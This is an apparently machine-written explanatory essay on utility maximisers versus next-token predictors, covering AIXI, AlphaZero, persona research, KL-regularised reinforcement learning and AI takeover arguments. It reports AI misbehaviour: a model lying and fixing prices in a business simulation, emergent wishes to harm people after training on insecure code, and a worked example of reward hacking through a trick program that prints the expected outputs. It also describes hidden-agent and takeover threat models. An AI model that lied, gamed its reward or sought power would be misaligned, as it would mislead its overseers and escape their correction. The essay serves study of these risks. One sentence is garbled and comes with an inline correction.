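# Will utility-maximising AI displace next-token predictors?

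## What is a utility maximiser, and how does a next-token predictor differ?

A utility maximiser is an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes it prefers, and picks the action with the highest expected number. A next-token predictor is a model trained on a large body of text to give high probability to whatever piece of text comes next. Much of the classical theory of AI risk, which concerns how very capable machines might escape human control, takes the utility maximiser as its standard case. The AI industry, however, has built its leading systems on language models, which start out as next-token predictors.

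Some conclude from this mismatch that utility maximisers are a different and inferior design, unlikely to displace language models, so arguments about their dangers mostly don't apply to the systems people build. Others reply that competition and adversaries will push any successful design towards choosing actions by their consequences, whether or not anyone writes a utility function into it.

Objectors ask why the expected utility maximiser should be the model of a dangerous AI. They argue that humans are generally capable but don't maximise a utility function, since their preferences shift with context and they cannot rank some pairs of options at all. Evolution produced capable creatures over a very long time without producing a maximiser. Gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections used to train modern AI models, has so far produced language models, which don't look much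 like maximisers either. The objectors add that nobody can point to a training method that reliably produces one. The strength of this objection depends heavily on what one means by a maximiser.

### Utility and expected utility

Most actions can lead to more than one outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each utility weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it as

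$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $A$ is the action, $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of the outcome if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the standard method for assigning utilities with the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the lottery seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

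Suppose the traveller must choose between two gambles. One gives an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The other gives Bangkok with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. An expected utility maximiser takes the Bangkok gamble, even though it offers no chance of the favourite destination. If Bangkok's utility were only 0.5, that gamble's expected utility would be 0.4 and the agent would choose the other one, even though the ranking of the three cities would be the same. Utilities therefore show how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another, as well as the order. The scale is arbitrary, though, so putting Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 produces the same choices.

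The observer built the utility function entirely from the traveller's answers to the lotteries. This is always possible if the traveller's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, and the observer can then describe the traveller as maximising expected utility. The traveller is therefore an *as-if utility maximiser*, meaning that the description fits the traveller's choices, however the traveller makes them.

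### A system that computes the best action

An *explicit utility maximiser* is something much more specific. Its design contains a utility function and a procedure that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Take a machine that has to decide whether its owner should carry an umbrella, with the numbers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for this choice:

1. It models the world, and its model puts the probability of rain at 0.6.
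2. It lists the available actions, which are to take the umbrella or to leave it.
3. It predicts outcomes. With the umbrella the owner stays dry but has something to carry, rain or no rain. Without it the owner gets wet if it rains and walks dry and unburdened if it doesn't.
4. It scores them: 5 for dry and burdened, 0 for wet, 10 for dry and unburdened. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.
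5. It chooses the action with the top score and takes the umbrella.

When the world changes, the machine runs the loop again. If the chance of rain drops to 0.4, leaving the umbrella scores 6 and the machine switches to that option, with no further training and no example of anyone having done so. Explicit maximisers are both attractive and worrying because, with a good enough model and enough computing power, they can behave in ways quite unlike anything they have done before.

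*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this way of working direct optimisation. The everyday example is a chess program that builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches and plays the move that leads to the best of them. The theoretical extreme is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising planner that no real computer can run. The essay contrasts direct optimisation with amortised optimisation, where a system uses many solved cases to learn a function that maps problems directly to answers. Learning that function takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little.

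A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns its situation into an action. A planner computes its policy afresh at each decision, while an amortised system has its policy stored in the numerical settings (weights) of a neural network. Some systems combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, searches ahead, but uses learned guesses about good moves and positions to keep the search manageable. The essay predicts, with a lot of uncertainty, that advanced AI will be a similar hybrid, mostly amortised.

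### A system that predicts the next token

Language models are at the amortised end. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a next-token predictor takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. *Pretraining* is the first and most general stage in making one. In the process described by Vassar College's course slides (2025), the model predicts each next word in a large body of text, and gradient descent is used to reduce its error. No one needs to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next.

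The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than mild doubt. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025) uses the natural logarithm and gives a loss of 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5, 2.303 for 0.1, and 4.605 for 0.01.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the true tokens of a three-token passage. The probability it assigns to the whole passage is their product, 0.045. The losses on the three tokens add up to about 3.10, which is the negative logarithm of 0.045. Lowering the total loss therefore means making the text people wrote more probable under the model.

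This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose "Charles" follows a context 70% of the time and "Darwin" follows it the other 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 does better whenever "Charles" appears, but its average loss is about 1.39. An explicit maximiser in the same position would choose its single best option instead of reproducing the 70/30 split.

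Vassar College describes text generation as a loop in which the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program draws one, and that token is added to the context before the next round. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At the low end, the program always picks the most likely token, while high values make the probabilities more even and the choice more random. Even at the low end, "most likely" means most likely to come next in text of this kind. No step in the procedure predicts what would happen in the world if someone read the sentence.

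Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, which trains a system to reproduce the behaviour in examples. The examples are human writing, which includes arguments, plans, proofs and working programs, so a model that predicts the writing well learns much of the skill needed to produce it.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), by contrast, the system tries things, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now put language models through RL after pretraining, so "next-token predictor" describes a current system's initial training better than it describes the finished system. A growing share of the improvement in AI comes from the refinement stages after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

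### Why a training objective is not yet a goal

One could object that a language model does have a utility function, which is to predict the next token correctly, with the loss as negative utility. In the online discussion *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, one contributor insists that the function is in the code, since training could not happen without it. Another replies that this is "the training signal, not the utility function."

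The second contributor seems right to me-free readers of the mathematics too.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read "The second contributor has the better case."]

One reason is timing. During training, a program outside the model computes the loss and adjusts the weights. Once developers release the model its weights normally stay fixed, and when it writes new text there is no true next token to compare with, so the score has no way of affecting what the model does. (A developer who kept training a model while it was in use would weaken this point.)

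Another reason is that pretraining cannot reward a model for making text easier to predict. A model that treated low loss as an outcome to bring about would have grounds to steer towards dull, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. But the training text is fixed in advance, and no prediction changes the token that follows it, so gradient descent favours only accurate prediction of that text.

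*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* points out that the common "model-free" methods in reinforcement learning, which learn a policy without planning ahead, use reward only to update the policy. The resulting policy repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past. It doesn't have to represent reward at all, let alone plan to get more.

A next-token predictor could still have a goal. If searching for solutions is the best way to fit the training data, training might produce a network that runs its own search, with something like an objective inside. According to the essay, this is hard within a single pass through the network, which has a fixed number of steps and little room for branching. It seems easier across many passes, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, and the essay says models already do basic planning when they reason step by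 step.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

"Utility maximisers will dominate" can mean at least four things:

- (a) Explicit utility maximisers will prevail.
- (b) The systems that prevail will be as-if utility maximisers.
- (c) They will be goal-directed: they will choose actions for the outcomes they expect, and change the actions when circumstances change.
- (d) Their goals will be about the whole world and without limit, so that more resources and more control always help.

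The objectors' puzzle is a serious challenge to (a) but a much weaker one to (c). Humans have no utility function written into them, yet they pursue money and power quite effectively, and some people who reject the maximiser model worry about AI for this reason.

Claim (b) is weaker than it sounds, because for any behaviour one can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about arguments for AI catastrophe, therefore distinguishes systems that an observer can describe with a utility function from systems whose workings must optimise a fixed one. Claim (b) is substantial only if the utility function is restricted to particular things, such as money or the state of the world.

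The same essay gives a test for (c). Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it for food, and is then placed six steps away. If it still walks three steps and paws the air, it was following a routine. It makes sense to credit the rat with a goal if it instead walks all six steps and presses the lever. The essay's criteria are that the system's parts push towards a common end and that the system gets round obstacles to it. A cactus meets only the first, because it grows spines to deter grazing animals but keeps growing them in a greenhouse, where there are none. Language models that repair their own failing code to finish a task plausibly meet both, at least for the length of the task.

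A chess program shows how (c) can hold without (d). If its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. It gives up a queen if that wins the game, and it plays far better than any human. Yet it never tries to distract its opponent or take over a second computer to think faster, because its list of actions contains only legal moves and its model of the world contains only the board. It is also close to an explicit maximiser, so even (a) does not imply (d).

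That safety comes from the list of actions and the model, not from the goal of winning. If a general-purpose system had the same goal and could also run commands on the computer hosting the game, tampering with the game would be one of the options it could score. Chess is therefore reassuring about more general systems only to the extent that developers keep those systems' actions and models narrow.

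There is also a wide gap between (c) and (d). *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines an assistant that works to get its user to a meeting next Thursday and, on another occasion, investigates a scientific question. The first goal extends well beyond the conversation, but it came from the user's request and need not carry over to the next request. Having a fixed preference across all tasks is a further step, and the essay finds the existing arguments for that step unconvincing.

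### What it would mean to dominate

"Dominant" is ambiguous too. A design may dominate in use, by doing most of the work people give to AI; in ability, by performing best on the tasks in question; or in control, by holding most of the decisions and resources that matter.

Chess programs lead in chess ability, but they make up very little of AI use and control nothing outside the game. A planning system that ran a few large funds or an army's logistics could have a great deal of control even if language models answered nearly all of the world's questions. Objectors who say language models have already won usually mean in use, and often in ability. The fear of a takeover is about control, and a rare design could still take over if it were far enough ahead in ability or if people let it make the decisions.

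## Why might language models keep their lead?

Language models might keep their lead mainly because they get most of their ability from records left by people who had already solved the problems. An explicit maximiser gets its ability from search, so it needs a score to aim at, a model of the world to search in, and enough computing power. Most of the work that people want done has such records but no such score or world model.

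### What an explicit maximiser needs

The umbrella machine worked because someone could list the outcomes and put a number on each. Suppose we instead want a machine to run a small company. Profit is the obvious score, but a machine that maximises profit may do so in ways its designers didn't have in mind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Designers could subtract points for lying, but then they would have to decide how much profit a lie is worth, and do the same for everything else people care about. Employers leave nearly all of this unsaid when they hire a human manager.

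Even with the right utility function, finding the best action may be hopeless. AIXI, the ideal planner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, shows what the full calculation involves. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step that counts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the world: when a general-purpose computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions, it outputs exactly those observations and rewards. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The rest of the formula averages total reward over everything the agent might observe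 and picks the best action at each step. In words, AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, trusts the simpler ones more, and does whatever leads to the most reward on average.

No computer can carry this out. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. A machine could improve its estimates of the weights by running more programs for longer, but it could never calculate how far off they still were. Hutter's cut-down version uses only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for up to $t$ steps, and it needs on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps for each decision. If $l$ is 1,000, about two lines of text, $2^l$ has 302 digits.

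This rules out an ideal maximiser but not every explicit one, since chess programs also approximate and play superbly. However, a planner that approximates needs a source of good guesses about which possibilities to ignore.

A utility-maximising AI could learn by trial and error, but reward is often sparse. Suppose a task has ten steps with ten options each, only one correct sequence, and a reward only at the end. Random attempts would succeed once in ten billion tries on average, and the failures would not show what went wrong. A learner with a written solution can be corrected at every step. This example exaggerates the gap, because real tasks usually allow partial credit and several right answers, but the learner with the written solution still has the advantage. A system that starts from nothing would also have to discover by experiment what it could have learned from text, such as that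 invoices have due dates and that customers dislike insults.

### Why success at games did not carry over

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is the best example of successful learning from scratch. It began with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A tree search used those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After each game, training moved the network's move estimates closer to the search's choices and its forecast of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network then made later searches better. After about 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played chess at a superhuman level. It also reached a superhuman level in Go and shogi (Japanese chess), all without learning from any human games.

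The games made learning much easier for AlphaZero. Their rules were fixed, so it could work out exactly what each move would do, and every game ended in a clear win, loss or draw. Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent of equal strength, so even as a beginner it won about as often as it lost, and reward was never as sparse as in the ten-step task.

MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, could plan without being given the rules. It learned a model that predicted only what planning required: rewards, likely winners and promising moves. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records on Atari video games. But it still had to play the real game to gain experience, and the game supplied the score. Its largest Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, or over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

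Nobody can restart a hospital or a law firm millions of times to see what works, and there is no agreed score for how well either performs. Mathematics and programming partly share the conditions AlphaZero had, because a computer can check the answer, and some new companies are again building systems around explicit objectives. For most other work, developers found it easier to start from text.

### What prediction supplies

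The training material for a predictor is plentiful and covers almost everything people write about. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model needs a way to multiply. To continue the records of many different chess games, it needs the rules of chess. The single objective of prediction therefore produces ability in many fields, and developers don't have to define success in each.

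Ordinary language also conveys much of what a utility function would have to specify. A user who asks a model to tidy up a report doesn't say that the figures must stay the same or that the author's name should remain on the cover. Human writing is full of evidence about what such requests mean, and developers can get pretrained models to use it with little extra work. They have made rudimentary assistants just by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

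A predictor's behaviour also starts out near human norms. Asked to run a company, it tends to produce what a manager might do. This is an advantage for safety, although people write about fraud, and a model can learn to imitate that too. Whether imitation also keeps a system near human ability is a separate dispute.

### One predictor, many characters

A model that learns from people who have goals may not acquire goals of its own. The pseudonymous writer janus made an influential argument for this view in the essay *Simulators* (2022). A contributor to *Does a LLM have a utility function?* summarises the argument as saying that a language model is a simulator, which isn't much of an agent itself but can produce characters who are agents.

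Marks and colleagues gave a pretrained model the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition and how he would act on it, but it didn't have to want the job. It could equally have continued a story in which David was generous, and no single utility function over the state of the world would explain both continuations.

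This is a good argument against attributing a goal to the predictor, but it is less reassuring about the characters the predictor simulates. If a character can send emails, they arrive whether or not the underlying model has a goal, so a scheming character with good tools could do the same harm as a system with goals of its own.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a good imitator of humans would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitation learner that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes the learner towards being indistinguishable from people, and so away from that outcome.

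Most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter consider involve some part of the imitator developing its own goal and taking control of the whole. In one version, because good prediction requires choices about where to direct attention, a part that makes those choices to improve accuracy might realise that controlling the world's computers would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have learned from experience in which its choices affected only the calculation of the next prediction. A model in which its choices affect only that calculation is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, and it fits that experience equally well.

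In another version, a hidden agent imitates people during training so that gradient descent doesn't change it, then pursues its own ends after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that some other part of the network must be doing the imitation. The hidden agent's only useful job during training is to approve that part's output, which requires no intelligence, so gradient descent should tend to put the space to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

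They also consider a model that takes itself to be a character in a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. They point out that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the real world, so imitating that author wouldn't give the model that knowledge.

The central argument is persuasive for a single faithful imitation of a single person. It is weaker for a million fast copies working together, because no human has been in that position, so there is no record of what one would do. It also doesn't cover a system that developers have further trained for reward. Cohen and Hutter themselves treat reinforcement learners as a separate case, because these systems choose actions to maximise reward.

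### Ability without drives

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a broader case in *The Resource Frame* (2026), first published in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He argues that we expect intelligent things to look after themselves because every intelligence we knew came from evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so animal intelligence evolved to serve survival. AI developers select weights, architectures and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for whether the individual system survives.

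Drexler thinks AI development produces "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and otherwise has no project of its own. He compares this development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which people selected for usefulness, often over traits that would have helped the animals in the wild. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems. Without a request, he writes, today's systems would "just sit there impassively until the end of time." That is true of a chatbot, but it is little evidence of how a system behaves during a request that takes three weeks to carry out.

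Drexler's claim is narrower than his original title suggests. He accepts that language models can pick up goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and that reinforcement learning or deliberate design can produce it too. He also accepts the classical argument that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, but he says it applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that only reason about them.

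Drexler thinks that even very large projects can do without such systems. Some models would draft plans and others would criticise them. People would choose between the plans, and further models would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. Companies already divide up work in roughly this way. Drexler adds that the burden of proof favours him, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one workable route that avoids it. He is right if the question is whether safe and powerful AI is possible. But one workable route isn't enough to forecast which design will prevail, because developers may know of it and still take another.

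### The persona account

While Drexler describes what training leaves out, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pretraining gives a model a large repertoire of characters, or personas. In their account, later training, called post-training, picks out and refines one of them, "the Assistant", and users mostly deal with that character. If so, training a model on some behaviour should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who behaves that way.

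Some otherwise strange results fit this well. Researchers trained models to put security holes into code when users had made simple, innocent requests, and the models went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code did not show this wider change. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it implied different things about the character of whoever wrote it.

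Language models also draw characters from fiction. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". The researchers had more or less asked for a villain, and the model gave them the best-known one, since paperclips are the standard example of a mad goal in writing about AI takeover. Nothing in Anthropic's training plausibly rewards an interest in paperclips.

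Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything. On one view, which they compare to an operating system, the underlying model merely runs the character and has no aims. On the opposite view, the model is an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes. One of their experiments suggests that the first view is a little too simple. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They then had the model continue the *user's* text from the point where the result would appear. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the pretrained model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made stayed close to even odds. Post-training had evidently shifted the predictions towards outcomes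 the Assistant prefers, even where the Assistant wasn't speaking. A neutral simulator would not have favoured heads in this way, though the result falls far short of showing a hidden agent with plans.

AlphaZero had no human characters to draw on, so its skill at pursuing a win must have come from reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any persona. They add that developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, but the persona account did not become noticeably worse at predicting behaviour. That is an informal impression from a developer's own staff, and it covers a single year.

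### Amodei's objection to the single-minded maximiser

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this research against the classical theory in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He says that people who think AI will inevitably seek power at humanity's expense have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. According to that argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually does so at humanity's expense.

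In particular, he thinks they assume without saying so that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers instead find that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. Post-training mostly selects among these motivations, but it can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from its goal alone.

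Amodei doesn't think a maximiser is inevitable, but he thinks models could still pose much of the same danger. He argues that they behave in many strange ways, and that some of this behaviour will be persistent, coherent and destructive. A model might take a moral idea to the extreme of killing people, or simply have a power-hungry personality. He also expects models to stay coherent for longer, because longer tasks require it.

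A contributor to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that the single narrow goal is a carefully argued conclusion and not a hidden assumption. The contributor's reasoning is that an agent may value many things, but if the value of each levels off at a different rate, nearly all resources end up going to whichever levels off most slowly. Suppose an agent spends $x$ units on gardens and $y$ on libraries, and its utility is

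$$U(x,y)=\left(1-e^{-x}\right)+\left(1-\frac{1}{1+y}\right)$$

Each term approaches 1, so in a sense the agent cares equally about gardens and libraries. The best split makes the last unit equally valuable in either use, which gives $x = 2\ln(1+y)$. With a million units to divide, the agent spends about 28 on gardens and the rest on libraries.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes an agent that already has a fixed utility function and can devote all its resources to maximising it. Under those assumptions, a maximiser with varied tastes can look single-minded. Amodei doubts that a highly capable system becomes a maximiser, and the mathematics doesn't show that it does.

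Other defenders of the classical theory accept the facts about present models but deny that they matter. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant agrees that language models show no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software is designed to create them. The participant sees no conflict with the classical theory, because it was always about far more capable systems, and a weak system's harmlessness is poor evidence that a strong one would be harmless.

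Some add that the laboratories are deliberately trying to build the agents that the theory describes. They argue that today's models are by-products of work towards a general system that can pursue difficult ends in the world on its own, and that the laboratories regard any shortfall from that as a fault to fix. Amodei's definition of powerful AI lends this some support, because it describes a system that can take on a task lasting days or weeks and complete it autonomously, as a smart employee would.

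The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that chatbots will stay as mild as they are now. It gives strong grounds for expecting goal-directed systems, since a system that works alone for weeks must notice obstacles and find ways round them, but much weaker grounds for expecting explicit maximisers or goals without limit. Amodei expects a system that asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would, and that resembles today's language models in form. A very able programming system might understand that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing and still only write the program, because training had shaped it to write programs, not to maximise the probability that programs exist.

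Defenders of the classical theory would say that a well-behaved system is either not yet powerful enough for the theory to apply or will lose to a system with fewer constraints. The first answer risks making the theory impossible to test, because any well-behaved system can be dismissed as too weak. A fairer test would give the same kind of system longer and longer tasks and check whether it starts to keep pursuing its aims after the tasks end.

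## What does reinforcement learning change in a next-token predictor?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce text that scores well, rather than to predict what a person would have written next. The further developers let the model move from its pretrained version to raise its score, the more it behaves like a maximiser of that score.

The leading systems of 2026 all receive some of this training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its methods in unusual detail, describes its training process in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. It also made more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and programming, by fine-tuning each on examples and then applying reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that this model had written. In this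 last stage the model again learns by imitation, but it imitates models shaped by reinforcement learning rather than people.

### From likely text to high-scoring answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements as the source of the score. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe three stages:

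1. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

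A reward model lets developers train for qualities such as helpfulness or humour, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. But it only estimates what people would prefer, and the language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a full training method for mathematics. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. A program checked each final answer against the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The algorithm then adjusted each answer's reward by subtracting the average reward for the 16 answers to that problem and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards, which showed how the answer compared with the others.

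Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so DAPO skips the problem. Its developers used this method to raise a pretrained model's score from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

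Pretraining scores each token separately, but this kind of RLVR scores the whole answer and makes every token in it more or less probable accordingly. An odd remark early in a proof becomes more probable if proofs containing it tend to succeed, even if no human mathematician would have made it. Training therefore selects tokens for their consequences, but only for consequences that affect the score.

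### A dial between predictor and maximiser

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model $\pi$ and a pretrained model $\pi_0$, it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one thought unlikely. If the new model always gives an answer to which the old one gave a probability of 0.1%, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

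Training then aims to maximise the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for an answer and $\beta$ (beta) is the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

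where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. When beta is very large, the second factor is close to 1 for every answer and the model remains a predictor. As beta approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. Beta therefore works as a dial from pure predictor to pure maximiser.

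Suppose the pretrained model answers a problem correctly 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for wrong answers. With $\beta$ at 1, training multiplies the weight of the correct answer by $e$, or about 2.7, and its probability rises to only 0.27%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the probability rises to 95.7%. The results differ because the penalty for always giving the correct answer is $6.9\beta$, which is far more than the reward when $\beta$ is 1 but only 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

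Now suppose the problem is a programming task and the scoring program also gives points for speed. A program that prints the expected outputs without computing anything would be very fast, and it earns a reward of 2. The pretrained model writes such a program once in a million attempts. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Beta | Wrong answers | Correct answer | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
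| 1 | 99.7% | 0.27% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 85.4% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

Lowering beta from 1 to 0.2 would make correct answers far more common, and the developer might hardly notice the trick. Halving beta to 0.1 would make the model use the trick almost every time. Pretraining made the correct answer 1,000 times as likely as the trick, but at a beta of 0.1 the trick's one extra point of reward multiplies its odds against the correct answer by 22,000.

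Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model is the prior belief, the reward is evidence, and the result is an updated belief. They point out that without the penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their reading supports the view that a fine-tuned model is still fundamentally a predictor, but only when beta is large enough for the prior to matter, because a small beta produces a maximiser.

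The formula describes where perfect training would end. In real training, an answer can be rewarded only after the model has produced it. At 8,192 answers a round, as in the DAPO recipe, a one-in-a-million approach would appear about once every 122 rounds, even if it could be used on every problem. If it produced the only success in a group of 16, that answer would get a value of about 3.9, the largest the method can give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero could never become more likely. Language models rarely assign a probability of zero, though, and whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones is a separate dispute.

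### How tightly developers hold the model

In RLHF, developers usually keep the penalty because a model trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason and notes that the reference point is often the fine-tuned model from the first stage rather than the pretrained one.

Developers of RLVR have been weakening the penalty. The DAPO recipe drops it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. DeepSeek kept the penalty for its previous model but varied its strength by field. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. *Budget Internalization* (2026) uses no such penalty in its main runs on three small models, and its comparison runs with a penalty set beta at only 0.001 and 0.01.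 With a reward of 1, even a beta of 0.01 makes the formula's end point practically the same as pure maximisation.

However, dropping the penalty doesn't by itself produce a pure maximiser, because training stops long before the end point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the model had moved a certain distance. Limiting the number of rounds can therefore have much the same effect as beta.

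Clipping also slows change by removing the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round. Increases can still compound across rounds, so a token that starts at 0.1% could approach certainty after about 38 rounds of 20% growth.

Pretraining also keeps some influence when there is no penalty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis in which the model then collapses onto the successful strategies that were most probable at the start. Suppose two methods always solve a problem, and the pretrained model uses one 2% of the time and the other 1%. With the penalty, the ideal model keeps this 2-to-1 ratio. Without it, the model uses only the more common method. Pretraining can therefore still determine which of several equally good strategies survives, but it can't preserve a strategy that scores worse.

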